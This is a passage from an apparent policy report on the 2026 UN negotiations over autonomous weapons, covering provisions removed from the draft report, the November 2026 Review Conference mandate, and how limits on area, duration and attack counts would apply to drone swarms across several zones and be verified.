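The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, because some states objected to "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties. It was one of four paragraphs of prohibitions that the ICRC (2026) had supported in August. Switzerland's delegate called the new draft a possible compromise, but warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk.

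More deletions followed. On the Friday, diplomats doubted that the states would agree, because of opposition from the United States and Russia (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair suspended the formal meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets talks run past their deadline. This may be why the chair dates the report's adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of 5 September.

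Much of the final editing took place with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to Tan. Tan and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both report that American and Russian diplomats succeeded in removing a requirement that people review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Both articles rely on The Washington Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the talks.

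The table compares the December draft with what these accounts establish about the adopted report.

| December 2025 draft | Content | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | Defines an autonomous weapon | Kept, with new wording |
| III.4 | Bars making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Removed on 3 September |
| III.6 | Requires human judgement and control | Kept, but tied to humanitarian law instead of all international law |
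| 7.A | Chain of command, human legal assessment, ethics | Reference to ethics removed. Fate of the rest unconfirmed |
| 7.B | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Unconfirmed |
| 7.C | No significant change of mission parameters without a person | Still in the text, as 36(d), just before adoption. Final wording unconfirmed |
| 7.D | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Unconfirmed |
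| 7.E | Defined perimeter, military objects only | Unconfirmed |
| III.8 | Applies the rules to design and development as well as use | References to design and development removed |

The limits on area, duration and number of engagements probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and would have had good reason to object to their removal, does not list them among the provisions lost. The chair's later summary also mentions measures that specify how people exercise control. But neither account confirms the wording of 7.B, 7.D or 7.E.

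The states also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability before the final text. The December draft did not contain these words, so the states had added them during 2026.

For zones, the loss of "design and development" may matter more. Engineers decide long before a mission whether a weapon can store a boundary, count its attacks or shut itself down. Rules that cover only use would apply to the commander who launches a weapon without a dependable geofence, but not to the ministry that bought it. The report still covers legal reviews of weapons, which could reveal this defect. Turkey, however, insists that each state carry out these reviews according to its own obligations.

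A United Nations transcript records that, before the adoption, the chair also explained how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. A system is judged by what it is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. Attacking a "specific group of targets" means attacking a group that the planners have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon finds the members, it can count as autonomous. On this reading, the US Air Force's Golden Horde bombs could count as autonomous if planners gave them only a category of target.

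According to Tan, several of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive. The American negotiators may have accepted the practices and objected only to including them in an international text. Or they may have wanted to leave room for a looser directive, since the revision was then under way. If the government publishes the new version, readers will be able to judge which explanation is more likely.

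### The decision of 21 November

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. The conference decides by consensus, so each of the convention's 128 member states has a veto.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night of the conference. The text began as a mandate for a "protocol". By about two in the morning, the states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and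 restrictions" had been removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same outcome. The expert group has a mandate to write the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" matters because limits on area, duration and number of attacks are restrictions. The group may still propose such limits, but an instrument containing only advice on training and testing would also fit the mandate.

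Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. Estimates of how many states support them depend on the question asked. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the higher figure midway through the conference, but Jurist describes those 98 states as "supporting or open to" such an instrument.

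The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, and its delegate had argued in September that they could reduce the harm of war. Turkey had said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new duties.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Since 2021 it has recommended that a treaty limit the duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. This test is stricter than the one in 7.B, which requires only that people be able to anticipate and control the effects of an operation. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets and on use near civilians would also apply.

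A Swiss ambassador presided over the conference, and Swiss officials called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. It gives the group a definite task and an end date. But a single state could still block the text in 2028 after two years of work, and a protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

### Applying the limits to ten zones

Suppose states adopted the December measures unchanged, and the corps opened ten keypads at once. Each keypad has its own group of six reusable drones, and each drone carries two bombs. To comply with 7.B and 7.E, the corps sets limits of one keypad (57 square kilometres), one hour and two attacks. The draft doesn't make clear whether such limits apply to each drone, each group or the whole operation.

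| The limits apply to | Area open at once | Longest possible duration | Most attacks in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone | 570 km² | No maximum, if fresh drones take over | 120 |
| Each group | 570 km² | No maximum, if fresh groups take over | 20 |
| The whole operation | 57 km² | One hour | 2 |

The phrase "scale of the operation" in 7.B supports the last row. But the same clause refers to the number of engagements the weapons can undertake, which a government could read as a separate limit on each system.

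The answer also depends on what a "system" is. The December draft defines one as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A swarm whose members divide targets among themselves would probably be one system. If software can also move drones between groups, all sixty drones might be one system, whose limits would have to cover all ten zones. A force could formally avoid that result by giving each group separate software. Separate software would at least make the groups less likely to act on one another's mistakes, although they could still share a faulty target profile.

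CSIS would go further and define the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A headquarters program that chose targets for ten zones would then be one weapon system, even if the drones never exchanged messages.

A corps that wanted ten zones would not accept a total of 57 square kilometres and two attacks, and would set larger totals, perhaps 570 square kilometres and 20 attacks. A limit on the whole operation would still be useful, because one person would have to choose the total and justify it. Each group would also need its own limits, because otherwise all 20 attacks could hit one village.

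A shared cap is harder to enforce than a separate one. Suppose the groups have used 19 of their 20 attacks, and all ten find a target before the count updates. Each one's count still shows one attack left, so all ten attack and the total reaches 29. Headquarters could prevent this by issuing 20 numbered permits, each held by only one drone, and programming the drones to attack only with a permit. A drone that lost its link could use the permits it already held but could not obtain more, so the total would never pass 20. The drawback is that a drone over an empty keypad may hold unused permits while another runs out.

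The "defined perimeter" in 7.E has a similar gap. If the ten keypads are scattered across one grid cell, staff could draw ten outlines or a single one around the whole cell. Both are defined perimeters, but the cell contains 36 keypads, so the single outline would open 3.6 times as much ground. A limit on total area would close this gap.

### When a swarm changes zones

Under 7.C, whether a swarm may move between zones by itself depends on whether the move changes its mission parameters, and so on how the commander wrote the order. If the order assigns group 4 to zone 4, a move to zone 5 changes the group's area of attack. It would be hard to call that change insignificant, because the draft lists geographical scope among the limits that matter. If the order lets every group attack in any of the ten zones, the same move changes no parameter.

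Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript supports the second approach. Turkey understands 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. This reading is reasonable for a drone that crosses a neighbouring zone to avoid a missile, as long as it doesn't attack anything there. It is less convincing for a drone that crosses to look for targets, because a commander could satisfy 7.C with one sentence that let the software send any weapon to any zone. The clause would then not require anyone to consider the move that destroyed the lorry at the farm.

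In September the chair preferred "material" to words such as "substantially", which the chair considered ambiguous, but neither word sets a threshold. Distance is a poor guide to whether a change matters, because a move of nine kilometres into a zone that staff searched five minutes ago may not affect the risk to civilians, while a boundary shift of 100 metres may take in a clinic. A better test would be whether the change could alter the legal assessment of an attack. Under that test, the software would need a person's approval to enter a zone whose images are outdated, even if the original order listed that zone.

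Moving drones between zones can also change the number of possible attacks. When six drones with two bombs each join six equally armed drones, the maximum number of attacks in that zone rises from 12 to 24, although its boundary stays the same. A limit on attacks per zone would prevent this increase, but a limit per drone would not.

### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Inspectors cannot tell a drone's geofence by looking at the drone, so a limit on its area is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which they can count. An operator can change the geofence in seconds, and the same aircraft may be confined to one keypad in the morning and have no boundary in the afternoon.

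Under the December draft, states would check their own compliance. They should review new weapons and any later changes that significantly affect how the weapons select targets, and test the weapons in realistic simulations. They must also have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. States may share their legal review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

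Tests can establish whether a weapon can keep its attacks inside a boundary. This is easier than testing target recognition, because the testers know exactly where the boundary is and can record every attack outside it. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks outside its geofence in fewer than one mission in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 missions without such an attack, most of them in simulation. Some missions should include jamming and false satellite signals, since an enemy will try both. However, the tests would not show which boundary a commander loaded on a particular day.

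A sealed record could help investigators check whether a drone's mission file was altered after launch. Before launch, staff would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with an inspector outside the chain of command. After a disputed strike, investigators would ask for the file, recalculate the code and compare the two. Nobody outside the chain of command would see the zones in advance, and the force would not have to hand over any source code.

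With this method, a dishonest force could deposit several files and later produce the most convenient one, so each fingerprint would have to include the drone's serial number and launch time. The record also proves only that the file existed, not that the drone used it. The drone could transmit the fingerprint of its loaded settings before every attack, but the state that builds it could program it to transmit a false one. The record would be more useful to a military investigating its own mistakes than to a rival that suspected that military of cheating.

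Outsiders would have to rely mostly on physical evidence. Wreckage can be informative, as it was after the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the location of a strike is much less so. Forces keep their zones secret so as not to warn the enemy, and without the coordinates outsiders can't tell whether an explosion was inside one. Even if they had the coordinates, a strike outside the zone could be the result of jamming, and a strike inside it wouldn't show that the weapon had any boundary.

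A limit on the number of autonomous attacks would be the hardest to verify from outside. Observers may be able to count explosions, but a drone that chose its own target can leave the same crater as one whose operator approved the attack. Observers would need the control records to tell the two apart, and a state could withhold those as military secrets.

A force can check much more of this before launch than outsiders can afterwards. The corps staff could put all ten mission files on one map, look for overlapping boundaries and mismatched end times, and add up the area, hours and permitted attacks. They could then compare the files with the commander's signed order.
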